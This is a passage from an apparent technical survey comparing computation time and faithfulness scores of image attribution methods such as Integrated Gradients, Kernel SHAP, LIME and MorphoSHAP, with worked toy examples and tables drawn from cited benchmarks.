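On ResNet-50, Kernel SHAP took 0.41 milliseconds per evaluation. At that speed, 50 steps of Integrated Gradients would take 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. Møller and colleagues measured 0.046 seconds, which is within this range, although the two machines may differ. The 0.81 seconds is 13 to 20 times as long as this estimate.

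One possible explanation is that Integrated Gradients used many steps. At Kernel SHAP's speed, 0.81 seconds is enough for about 1,975 forward passes, or 660 to 990 gradients. The same calculation gives 770 to 1,160 gradients for ViT-B/16 and 530 to 790 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

The other possibility is that Integrated Gradients ran in small batches. If its fifty steps ran one at a time, a total of 0.81 seconds would mean about 16 milliseconds per step. That is believable, because Grad-CAM, which needs one forward pass and a short backward pass, took about 10 milliseconds on the same network. Kernel SHAP must have used large batches, since 1,024 separate calls at 10 milliseconds each would take about ten seconds.

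The differences between networks fit the first explanation better. If each call processes a single image, the time should depend mainly on how many operations the processor has to start, which is fairly similar for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. But Integrated Gradients took 3.8 times as long on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, close to the ratio of 3.2 for Kernel SHAP. We would expect similar ratios if arithmetic took up most of the time in both methods. This is weak evidence, and a mixture of many steps and moderate batches is also possible. Either way, the result does not contradict the forward-pass calculation, which assumed 50 steps and equal speed.

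The number of evaluations a method uses can differ from its stated budget. Prabhakaran and colleagues report a budget of 1,024 coalitions for all masking methods, but the methods took different amounts of time. Their own method, MorphoSHAP, which applies Kernel SHAP to nested shapes that it finds in the image, took 0.13 seconds on average, compared with 0.82 for Kernel SHAP on superpixels and 0.29 for ShapBPT.

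Kernel SHAP, which used 1,024 evaluations, took 0.93 seconds longer with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50. ShapBPT took 0.10 seconds longer and MorphoSHAP 0.07. If all three ran the networks at the same speed, we can estimate that ShapBPT used about 110 evaluations and MorphoSHAP about 80.

For MorphoSHAP, the likely reason is that some images contain few shapes. An image with six shapes has only 64 coalitions, and the SHAP library does not repeat coalitions to fill the budget. When Prabhakaran and colleagues raised the budget from 1,024 to 4,096, the time rose by only half, from 3.09 to 4.64 seconds including scoring the maps, which fits this explanation. Much of MorphoSHAP's speed advantage over Kernel SHAP on superpixels may therefore come from having fewer regions to explain.

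### How time grows with network depth

The O-Shap timings for four sizes of ResNet on 224 by 224 pixel images show how much of each method's time goes into running the classifier. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how the score changes.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Growth from 18 to 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per forward pass, billions | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 times |
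| RISE, seconds | 2.82 | 4.32 | 5.80 | 10.34 | 3.7 times |
| Occlusion, seconds | 36.38 | 59.90 | 88.14 | 122.79 | 3.4 times |
| Integrated Gradients, seconds | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 2.2 times |
| SHAP, seconds | 2.00 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 4.11 | 2.1 times |
| h-Shap, seconds | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 2.0 times |
| O-Shap, seconds | 2.36 | 2.38 | 2.52 | 2.55 | 1.1 times |

RISE and Occlusion do little besides running the classifier, so their times grow almost as fast as the arithmetic. O-Shap's time rises by only 0.19 seconds. If the part it spends on the classifier grew about 3.5-fold, as the times of RISE and Occlusion did, then running ResNet-18 took less than 0.1 seconds of its 2.36-second total. Nearly all the rest must be spent on work such as finding edges, merging segments and tracking the hierarchy. For a method like this, the number of model evaluations is a poor predictor of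 running time, and a faster classifier would barely help.

The running time of LIME and Kernel SHAP on superpixels also includes a fixed part, because both methods segment the image before the first evaluation. This part matters more as evaluations become faster. At 0.41 milliseconds each, 1,000 evaluations take 0.41 seconds, so a 0.2-second segmentation would be about a third of the total.

Integrated Gradients took twice as long on ResNet-50 as on ResNet-34, although ResNet-50 needs only about a tenth more arithmetic. ResNet-50 has wider layers, which produce three times as many numbers to store and move. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-101 produces even more and was slightly faster than ResNet-50. Counting multiply-adds therefore predicts the order of magnitude of the running time, but not small differences between networks.

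None of the four papers reports times for a DenseNet, and the ResNet times are not a safe substitute. DenseNet-121 needs about 2.9 billion multiply-adds, fewer than ResNet-50, but it has more layers and more connections between them, so it may be slower than that count suggests, especially with one image at a time.

### How time grows with image size

The O-Shap paper also timed the methods on ResNet-50 at five image sizes. The largest image had 64 times as many pixels as the smallest, and SHAP took 2.6 times as long on it. The paper describes SHAP's time as growing exponentially with the number of pixels, but in these measurements it grew much more slowly than the number of pixels.

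A straight line fits the measured times well as the number of pixels grows. The third column below shows the times predicted by a line through SHAP's first and last measurements.

| Image size | SHAP, seconds | SHAP, straight line | Integrated Gradients, seconds | O-Shap, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 96 × 96 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 128 × 128 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
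| 224 × 224 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| 256 × 256 | 4.19 | 4.19 | 1.32 | 3.19 |

The line is within about 6% of all three measurements in between. We would expect this from a program that runs a fixed number of model evaluations, because a convolutional network's arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The running time also includes a fixed part of about 1.6 seconds. The exponential formula applies to exact Shapley values for single pixels, which would take 2^1,024 evaluations even for the smallest image, so the program must have computed an approximation.

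O-Shap's times also lie close to a straight line, slightly steeper than SHAP's. O-Shap was faster than SHAP at every size in the table because its fixed part is much smaller. If both lines continued, O-Shap would become slower than SHAP at about 520 by 520 pixels. The paper also describes Integrated Gradients as less efficient than O-Shap on larger images, but in the measured times Integrated Gradients was faster from 128 by 128 pixels upwards.

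Larger images require more evaluations to keep the same level of detail in pixels. In occlusion with a fixed patch size, for example, a larger image has more positions to test, and each test takes more arithmetic. Occlusion's time rose from 1.03 seconds at 32 by 32 pixels to 92.62 seconds at 256 by 256. The computation needed for exact Owen values on a tree of rectangles grows similarly. LIME and Kernel SHAP avoid the extra evaluations if the number of superpixels stays the same, but each superpixel then covers more pixels.

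Vision transformers need further computation for attention, which compares every patch with every other. This computation grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the comparisons by 16. Computation in the other layers grows in proportion to the number of patches.

### Computation before the first explanation

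Seconds per image can also leave out work done in advance, such as training. Møller and colleagues trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to predict attribution maps from the classifier's internal outputs. Once trained, Ra-NEM needs one forward pass through each network and no gradient. On ResNet-50, it took 0.003 seconds per image, compared with 0.046 for Integrated Gradients and 9.2 for RISE.

Training Ra-NEM for ResNet-50 took 700 seconds on 10,000 images. With that training time included, Ra-NEM saves time over RISE after 76 explanations, but over Integrated Gradients only after about 16,000. Training for VGG16 took 980 seconds. Each classifier needs its own Ra-NEM, so the training time has to be made up again whenever the classifier changes.

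Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, went further with an explainer that, once trained, does not run the classifier. However, it takes more preparation. They first generate maps for the training images with several existing methods, remove near-duplicates, score the remaining maps on ten measures of faithfulness, and train the explainer on those that score well. The total computation therefore includes running the slower methods on the whole training set and the many model evaluations needed for scoring.

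## Faithfulness scores and what they measure

A slower method is worth using only if it produces a more faithful map, and faithfulness is harder to measure than time. Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real network, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, mostly by hiding the regions a map ranks highly and recording how the target score changes.

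### Faithfulness, localisation, stability and plausibility

Faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the classifier's output depends on, differs from three other properties that evaluations often measure:

- Localisation is how well the map overlaps the labelled object. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit if its highest attribution lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that if a network recognises a car partly by the road, a map that correctly highlights the road loses points.
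- Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, included a fixed blob in the centre of the image as a dummy map. It never changes, so it got the best possible result on two stability measures.
- Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the map. An edge detector produces maps that look much like real attribution maps, although it never runs the network.

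Faithfulness has no agreed definition beyond this general idea. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that faithfulness scores are themselves a kind of explanation method, because each defines importance by its own procedure. It also criticises removal-based scores for crediting suppressors, which are inputs that carry no information about the label but help the model cancel noise in another input. Under the definition used here, that credit is correct, because the model's output depends on the suppressor. It would be wrong only if the map were meant to show which inputs are related to the label.

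### Deletion, insertion and the perturbation curve

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common scores, deletion and insertion. To compute the deletion score, the software sorts the pixels by attribution, sets a batch of the highest-ranked ones to a constant value, runs the classifier, and repeats these steps until it has removed the whole image. The score is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels removed. Lower is better, because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

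Let Sₖ be the set of the k highest-ranked regions out of M. With equal steps, the areas are

Deletion = (1/M) · Σ over k = 1, …, M of ½ ( v(N∖Sₖ₋₁) + v(N∖Sₖ) )

Insertion = (1/M) · Σ over k = 1, …, M of ½ ( v(Sₖ₋₁) + v(Sₖ) )

Stassin and colleagues used 224 steps per curve. With that many steps, scoring one map on both measures takes about 450 model evaluations, almost as many as Partition SHAP uses by default to produce a map.

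Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillers for insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred canvas because patches restored on a plain one have sharp borders, and the classifier may label an oval patch as a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem. Deletion uses a plain fill because blurring small areas removes too little, since a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

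An older score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages the drop in the target score over the first L removals:

AOPC = ( 1/(L + 1) ) · Σ over k = 1, …, L of ( v(N) − v(N∖Sₖ) )

The score is the average of this result over all images, and higher is better. If L is small, the score depends only on the top-ranked regions. The same formula can be used starting with the least important regions, in which case lower is better.

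With the same filler, removing the least important regions first produces the same masked images as inserting the most important first, in reverse order. The areas under the two curves are therefore equal, as *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) points out for methods that give each feature a single number.

### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Two other scores use the attributions themselves as well as their order. Faithfulness correlation hides random sets of regions H, usually all of the same size, and computes the Pearson correlation between the total attribution of each hidden set and the resulting drop in score:

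corr over H of ( Σ φᵢ over i in H ,  v(N) − v(N∖H) )

A simpler version hides one region at a time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the underlying requirement that each attribution be proportional to the change caused by removing its feature. This requirement conflicts with the Shapley value when regions can replace one another. In the earlier example of two dog ears, either of which is enough for the label, both ears should get zero under this test, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

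Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the squared error instead of the correlation. For masking, it is

average over H of ( Σ φᵢ over i in H − ( v(N) − v(N∖H) ) )²

Lower is better. The result depends on how often the software draws sets of each size.

### Scoring the toy case

The toy classifier needs both eyes (A and B) and the mouth (C), but not the wall (D). The maps in the earlier sections gave the four regions different numbers, but every map ranked D last.

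Hiding the highest-ranked region lowers the score from 1 to 0, where it stays, so the deletion score is 0.125. Insertion raises the score to 1 at the third region, so the insertion score is 0.375. With L = 4, the AOPC is 0.8. Every map that ranks D last gets these three results, which are the best possible. They would be the same if a method doubled all its attributions or assigned the mouth an attribution a hundred times as large as an eye's.

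The other two scores do differ between the maps. In the table, the correlation comes from hiding one region at a time, and the infidelity is the average over all 16 possible sets of hidden regions.

| Map | Attributions of A, B, C, D | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.02 | 1 | 0.13 |
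| Partition SHAP | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Partition SHAP, siblings always visible | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, −1/4 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

The last map shows the wall as evidence against a face, yet its deletion and insertion scores are perfect. Rank-based scores do not depend on the magnitudes of the attributions, so they cannot test completeness or show whether a method divides credit sensibly among the regions that matter.

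Correlation depends on the proportions of the attributions, not their scale, so all three maps that give the eyes and mouth equal weight score 1. It also depends on how many regions are hidden at once. If the software always hides two, every hidden set includes an eye or the mouth and the drop is always 1, so the correlation is undefined.

Infidelity takes scale into account, but a lower value does not always mean a better map. In the toy case, the attributions (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.2) have the lowest possible infidelity, 0.11. They give the wall almost half as much credit as an eye, although the wall never affects the score. Hiding any part of the face causes the full drop of 1. A sum of separate credits cannot reproduce this, and giving the wall some credit reduces the average error.

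Deletion is also less strict than insertion here. If a map ranks the wall second, its insertion score falls to 0.125, but its deletion score is still perfect because hiding the first region already lowers the model's score to 0.

### Masked images, ROAR and ROAD

The class probability can fall during deletion because the classifier has lost evidence or because the masked image is unlike anything in the training data. The deletion curve combines both effects. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masks to a comparison of attribution methods to expose this problem, and found that masking isolated pixels lowers the probability by more than the loss of their information explains.

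Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019. It computes an attribution map for every image in the data set, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, and trains a new network of the same design on the modified images. The more the new network's accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. The original network could lose accuracy because masked images are unfamiliar to it, but the new network has been trained on them, so unfamiliarity no longer explains the fall.

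However, ROAR measures the accuracy of the new network, while the maps explain the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises cows only by the grass. Faithful maps highlight the grass and ROAR removes it, but the new network can learn to recognise the cow itself. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful maps score poorly. ROAR also scores only whole methods, not individual maps.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map leads ROAR to blank out the object, and the new network can infer the answer from where the blank area is. To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. With masks from one variant of Integrated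 Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

As an alternative to retraining the model, ROAD (Remove and Debias) makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together.

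Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Rankings compared | Constant filler | ROAD's filler |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
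| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD, which does not retrain the model, and 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which does. The time saved and the agreement between the two tests are good reasons to skip retraining, but the agreement does not prove that either test is right. The experiment does not cover LIME or SHAP, because all eight methods were variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, another gradient method.

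*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which proposes a rival score, tested ROAR and ROAD on problems where the important features are known. Neither score reliably distinguished good attributions from bad ones. On tabular data, ROAR scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the true quality of the attributions.

ROAD's filler may also restore what the test is supposed to remove. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a single missing pixel is easy to reconstruct from its neighbours, while a missing block is not. ROAD should therefore give lower scores to maps whose top pixels are scattered. Other soft fillers have a similar weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden superpixels and found that lime's default, each superpixel's own mean colour, hid less from the classifier than using any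 single colour for all of them. The difference grew with the number of superpixels.

### When the score masks as the method does

Deletion and insertion scores use masked images, as LIME, Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP do. If the score and the method use the same filler, the score tests the map on the same value function v that produced it, with any artefacts the filler introduces.

In the brain scan from the first section, a masking method with black filler marks irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour. A deletion test that also uses black filler removes those parts early, the tumour probability falls, and the map gets a good score. A deletion test with a different filler might reveal the mistake.

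Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured this advantage in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They estimated Shapley values for 25 superpixels with each of four fillers, then evaluated each resulting map on two scores, computing each score with all four fillers. In six of the eight comparisons, the best map was the one made with the same filler as the score. In the other two, the map with the matching filler came second by at most 0.0015.

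Scoring a map with the same fill method used to compute it gives it an advantage that can reverse a ranking. One score is the area under the curve when the least important regions are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. A perfect map would score 1 and a random one 0. When the score used inpainting, Shapley values computed with inpainting got 0.47 and those computed with the mean colour got 0.40. When the score used the mean colour, the mean-colour map was ahead by 0.04.

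Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values computed with the wrong filler still beat every other kind of method, the best of which scored 0.35. But the score was computed by hiding the same 25 superpixels used for the Shapley values, so changing the filler removed only part of their advantage. A stricter test would use both regions and fillers that none of the methods had used.

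Integrated Gradients can also benefit when a deletion test replaces pixels with the data set's mean colour. Many networks receive pixel values from which the software has subtracted this mean, so the usual baseline of zeros is an image in the mean colour. For these networks, the test ends at the same image from which Integrated Gradients starts.

### Regions of different sizes

A pixel map and a superpixel map can get very different faithfulness scores even if both are correct. Suppose a segmentation divides an image of 50,176 pixels into 50 superpixels of equal size, about 1,004 pixels each. The model's target score is the visible share of an object that fills exactly ten superpixels. One map ranks pixels and the other ranks superpixels, and both rank the whole object above the rest of the image.

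Suppose each step hides one of the map's own regions. With the superpixel map, five steps hide half of the object. The target score falls to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5 below its original value, so the AOPC with L = 5 is 1.5/6 = 0.25. With the pixel map, five steps hide only five of the object's 10,035 pixels, and the AOPC is 0.00025. The scores differ by a factor of 1,000 even though the two maps are equally good.

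Measuring the curve against the share of the image hidden, rather than the number of steps, solves this problem and gives both maps a deletion score of 0.1. It does not help when the classifier depends on a small detail. Suppose the classifier's score falls evenly to zero as 100 particular pixels are hidden. With the pixel map, those pixels can be removed by hiding 0.2% of the image, which gives a deletion score of about 0.001. The first step with the superpixel map hides 2%, so its deletion score is about 0.01, ten times worse, even if it ranks the right superpixel first.

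Part of that difference is justified, because the pixel map locates the detail more precisely. But a map gains the same advantage if it finds a few pixels whose removal merely confuses the classifier. All pixels in a superpixel have the same attribution, so if the software removes a fixed number of pixels per step, a superpixel map's score also depends on how the software breaks ties.

The usual remedy is to score all maps on one common set of regions. Blücher and colleagues average the pixel attributions within each of 25 to 5,000 superpixels. This makes the steps equal, but positive and negative attributions within a superpixel can cancel out, and one of the methods may have already used the same regions. Repeating the test with several segmentations at several sizes would show how much the result depends on the choice of regions.

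### Why scattered pixels do well on deletion

A deletion test on a speckled Integrated Gradients map sets the top pixels to a constant, which covers the image with tiny, sharp-edged dots. The dots disturb the texture across the image, so the classifier can fail while a person would still recognise the object. In an insertion test, a few scattered pixels on a blurred or black canvas do not form an ear or a wheel, so the class probability stays low until the test has restored much of the image.

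The ImageNet results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fit this explanation:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.27 |
| RISE | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.051 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients does better than LIME on deletion but worse on insertion, so which method ranks higher depends on the score used. Scores also cannot be compared between papers. Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.12 and an insertion score of 0.69 for LIME on ResNet-50, both more than twice the values in this table.

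*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found a similar pattern on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 when removed pixels were inpainted. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the score faster at first than removing those ranked highest by any other method, but then the decline stalled. The paper connects this to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network fail. Stassin and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On ResNet-50, a map of random numbers ranked well on deletion, although it contains no information about the network and its top pixels are scattered across the image.

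Researchers disagree about which score to prefer. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. It also notes that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps score better on insertion, even when the maps come from the same method and differ only in grid size. The argument for deletion is weaker for pixel maps, because changing a few hundred scattered pixels, less than 1% of the image, can make it unlike the training data. Hiding patches instead of single pixels reduces this effect.

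### How consistent the scores are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined the scores with statistics from psychological testing. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They used AOPC in both orders and the one-pixel version of faithfulness correlation, replacing pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

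Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a score ranks the methods across images. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. The average scores over 10,000 images were precise, so a benchmark can have a clear overall winner but be a poor guide to the best map for a particular image.

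The scores also ranked the methods differently. When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method was a version of SHAP if they were replaced with random colours, and the gradient multiplied by the input if they were replaced with the mean colour. When the least important pixels were removed first, both methods did worse than the edge detector, which ignores the network. One reason is that both also give negative attributions, so this test starts by removing evidence against the class. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing that evidence could hardly raise the score. On the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, both methods did better than a random order.

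The one-pixel correlation was close to zero for every method. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and stress that the problems they found may not always occur. Nishankar and colleagues later found that faithfulness correlation also failed to distinguish between methods on larger networks.

Blücher and colleagues tested how the choice of masking changes the ranking of attribution methods. They combined five fillers, four numbers of superpixels and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked four attribution methods, plus smoothed versions of two of them, against a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first.

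Integrated Gradients moved from one end of the faithfulness ranking to the other when the filler used to replace removed parts of the image changed. The table compares it with saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) under two fillers. One pastes in content from a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model to generate realistic content.

| Filler | Regions removed first | Ranking |
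|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |
| Random training image | Least important | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Blücher and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by differences in R, the area under the curve when regions are removed in random order. A harsh filler makes the classifier fail regardless of which regions are removed first, so R is small. Removing the most important regions first can lower the area by at most R, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. Removing the least important first can raise it by at most 1 − R, so that order is more informative with a harsh filler and less so with a gentle one. The choice of filler changed R far more than the number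 or shape of the superpixels did.

They therefore subtract one area from the other, which cancels the random baseline R and lets the difference reach 1 with any filler. In the toy case, a perfect ranking scores 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25, while a random order averages 0.1875 on both areas and scores 0. Across the 40 set-ups, using the difference reduced the number of rankings of the methods to seven, which disagreed only about neighbouring methods near the bottom. The subtraction takes almost no extra computation if deletion and insertion have already been computed with the same filler. But it would not remove a bias that affects every set-up, such as shared regions.

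Stassin and colleagues compared 14 evaluation measures, six of them for faithfulness, on nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, an edge filter and a fixed central blob. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. On VGG-16, the real methods also scored so similarly that their ranking meant little.

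Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random filler. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings for two fillers was sometimes below 0.2 when the deletion test removed single pixels, but always above 0.85 when it removed patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Removing patches made the ranking depend less on the filler, although the random map also ranked well in this version of the test on ResNet-50.

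### Maps built to score well

A high score can also come from a route through the network that the original prediction did not use. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by optimising a map directly for insertion. Their procedure adjusts a series of nested masks to maximise the class score produced by the visible pixels. The resulting maps got the highest insertion scores on every network tested but were fragmented and noisy.

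Zhang and McMillan tested whether the optimised maps' insertion scores depended on the internal channels that supported the network's prediction on the original image. They switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then ran the insertion test again with those channels off. The optimised maps kept 79% to 82% of their insertion score, so most of the score did not depend on those channels. The optimisation could also make the network predict the target class from a completely black image.

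The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the original image. This lowers the insertion score somewhat but produces maps that depend more on the original channels.

The optimised map is faithful if the question is which pixels are enough to produce the label, but not if the question is why the network gave that label to the original photograph. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Partition SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not optimise insertion, so they are less prone to this problem than a method such as DeepFaith, which is trained on maps selected for high faithfulness scores.

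## What extra computation buys in faithfulness

A user can put extra computation into the same method or switch to a more computationally intensive one. With the same method, extra computation only brings the estimate closer to the values the method is designed to compute, so it stops helping once the estimate has converged, even if the map is unfaithful. Switching methods may change which values are estimated, so the new map could be more or less faithful.

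### A larger budget for the same method

Rashid and colleagues ran LIME, Partition SHAP on rectangles and their own colour trees with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model evaluations, alongside five gradient-based methods. They measured insertion, deletion and two localisation scores based on intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that the highlighted region and the labelled object share, divided by the total area they cover. The two scores are the best IoU at any threshold and the average IoU over all thresholds.

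| Data | Images | Model | Colour trees compared with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | ResNet-50 | Better deletion and IoU, slightly worse insertion |
| ImageNet-S50 | 574 | Ideal linear model | Better at every budget |
| ImageNet-S50 | 621 | Swin, a vision transformer | Better on all scores |
| ImageNet-S50 | 593 | ViT-B/16 | Clearly better |
| MS-COCO | 274 | YOLO11s, an object detector | Better on most scores |
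| CelebA faces | 400 | Small convolutional network | More precise localisation |
| MVTec hazelnuts | 280 | Anomaly detector | Clearly better |

The paper plots the scores and running times but does not tabulate them. Across the experiments, colour trees with 100 evaluations beat most of the competing methods, which include LIME and rectangles with up to 1,000 evaluations. Better regions can therefore make up for a much smaller budget. The paper's statistical tests do not isolate the effect of the budget, because they only check whether all the methods have the same average score.

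The choice of regions matters so much because each further cut along a path roughly doubles the number of evaluations. With 100 evaluations, Partition SHAP can make five cuts along one path, down to a rectangle of 28 by 56 pixels. With 1,000, it can make eight cuts, down to a square of 14 by 14 pixels. A tree that isolates the object with one fewer cut needs about half as many evaluations.

Rashid and colleagues raised the number of superpixels from 20 to 100 to 200 along with the sample budget, keeping five samples per superpixel, so the LIME results mix the effects of both changes. A tenfold increase in samples reduces the standard error of each coefficient about threefold if the residuals stay the same size. But spreading the same evidence over ten times as many superpixels shrinks each coefficient about tenfold, so the noise grows relative to the coefficients. A plateau in LIME's scores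 would therefore not mean that more samples are useless for a fixed segmentation. For the hazelnut experiment, the appendix gives as many superpixels as samples in one place and a fifth as many in another. In the first case, the fit would have more unknowns than data.

The correct attribution is known for the ideal linear model, whose score is the visible share of the labelled object's pixels. Every object pixel should get the same credit, and all other pixels should get none. If the object fills a quarter of the image, a perfect map has an insertion score of 0.875, a deletion score of 0.125 and a best IoU of 1. Its average IoU is only 0.47, because most thresholds select too few or too many pixels.

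The convergence test in which rectangles needed a much larger budget than colour trees used this linear model, with budgets from 100 to 2,000 in steps of 100. It mainly measures how quickly each tree finds the object's outline. A rectangle has the same effect in every context in a linear model, so Partition SHAP gains no information by evaluating it in more contexts. LIME has no sampling error here either once it has 21 suitably varied samples for 20 superpixels, and any remaining error comes from superpixels that cross the outline. On a real network, a rectangle's effect depends on context and samples are noisy, so the budget at which scores level off could be quite different.

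Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the budget on three real networks, varying one MorphoSHAP setting at a time, with 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 satellite images. By default, MorphoSHAP discards any nested shape that overlaps earlier ones by more than 50%.

| Setting | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds, including scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 coalitions | 0.871 | 0.264 | 1.34 |
| 128 coalitions | 0.875 | 0.245 | 1.71 |
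| 256 coalitions | 0.875 | 0.244 | 2.04 |
| 1,024 coalitions (default) | 0.875 | 0.244 | 3.09 |
| 4,096 coalitions | 0.875 | 0.244 | 4.64 |
| Default, overlap limit 10% | 0.854 | 0.249 | 1.68 |
| Default, overlap limit 90% | 0.902 | 0.213 | 7.59 |
| Default, white filler | 0.839 | 0.186 | – |
| Default, black filler | 0.786 | 0.337 | – |

Beyond 256 coalitions, the scores do not change in the third decimal place. One reason is that images with few shapes have few coalitions. Another is that insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the shapes, which can stop changing before the attributions do. Kernel SHAP on 50 superpixels may therefore need more samples before its scores level off.

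A higher overlap limit keeps more shapes and improves both scores. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, since more shapes also mean smaller steps along the curve. The filler has a larger effect than the budget. Changing the filler from white to black raises the deletion score by 0.151, while increasing the budget from 32 to 4,096 coalitions lowers it by 0.020.

The deletion scores in this test are comparable only with one another. The default setting scores 0.244 in this test, but in the main experiment it scores 0.126 on ImageNet and 0.116 on the satellite images. Selecting 200 images at random is very unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the two experiments probably computed deletion differently.

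### Kernel SHAP, rectangles and Integrated Gradients on ImageNet

In their main experiment, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods on three networks, nominally using 1,024 coalitions for every masking method. Each cell gives the deletion score followed by the insertion score on ImageNet.

| Method | Published average | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
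| Integrated Gradients | 0.144 / 0.435 | 0.142 / 0.397 | 0.137 / 0.654 | 0.156 / 0.607 |
| Kernel SHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.227 / 0.749 | 0.291 / 0.818 | 0.195 / 0.663 |
| Rectangle tree | 0.280 / 0.847 | 0.301 / 0.869 | 0.244 / 0.771 | 0.179 / 0.741 |
| Colour tree | 0.175 / 0.792 | 0.182 / 0.802 | 0.215 / 0.866 | 0.131 / 0.733 |
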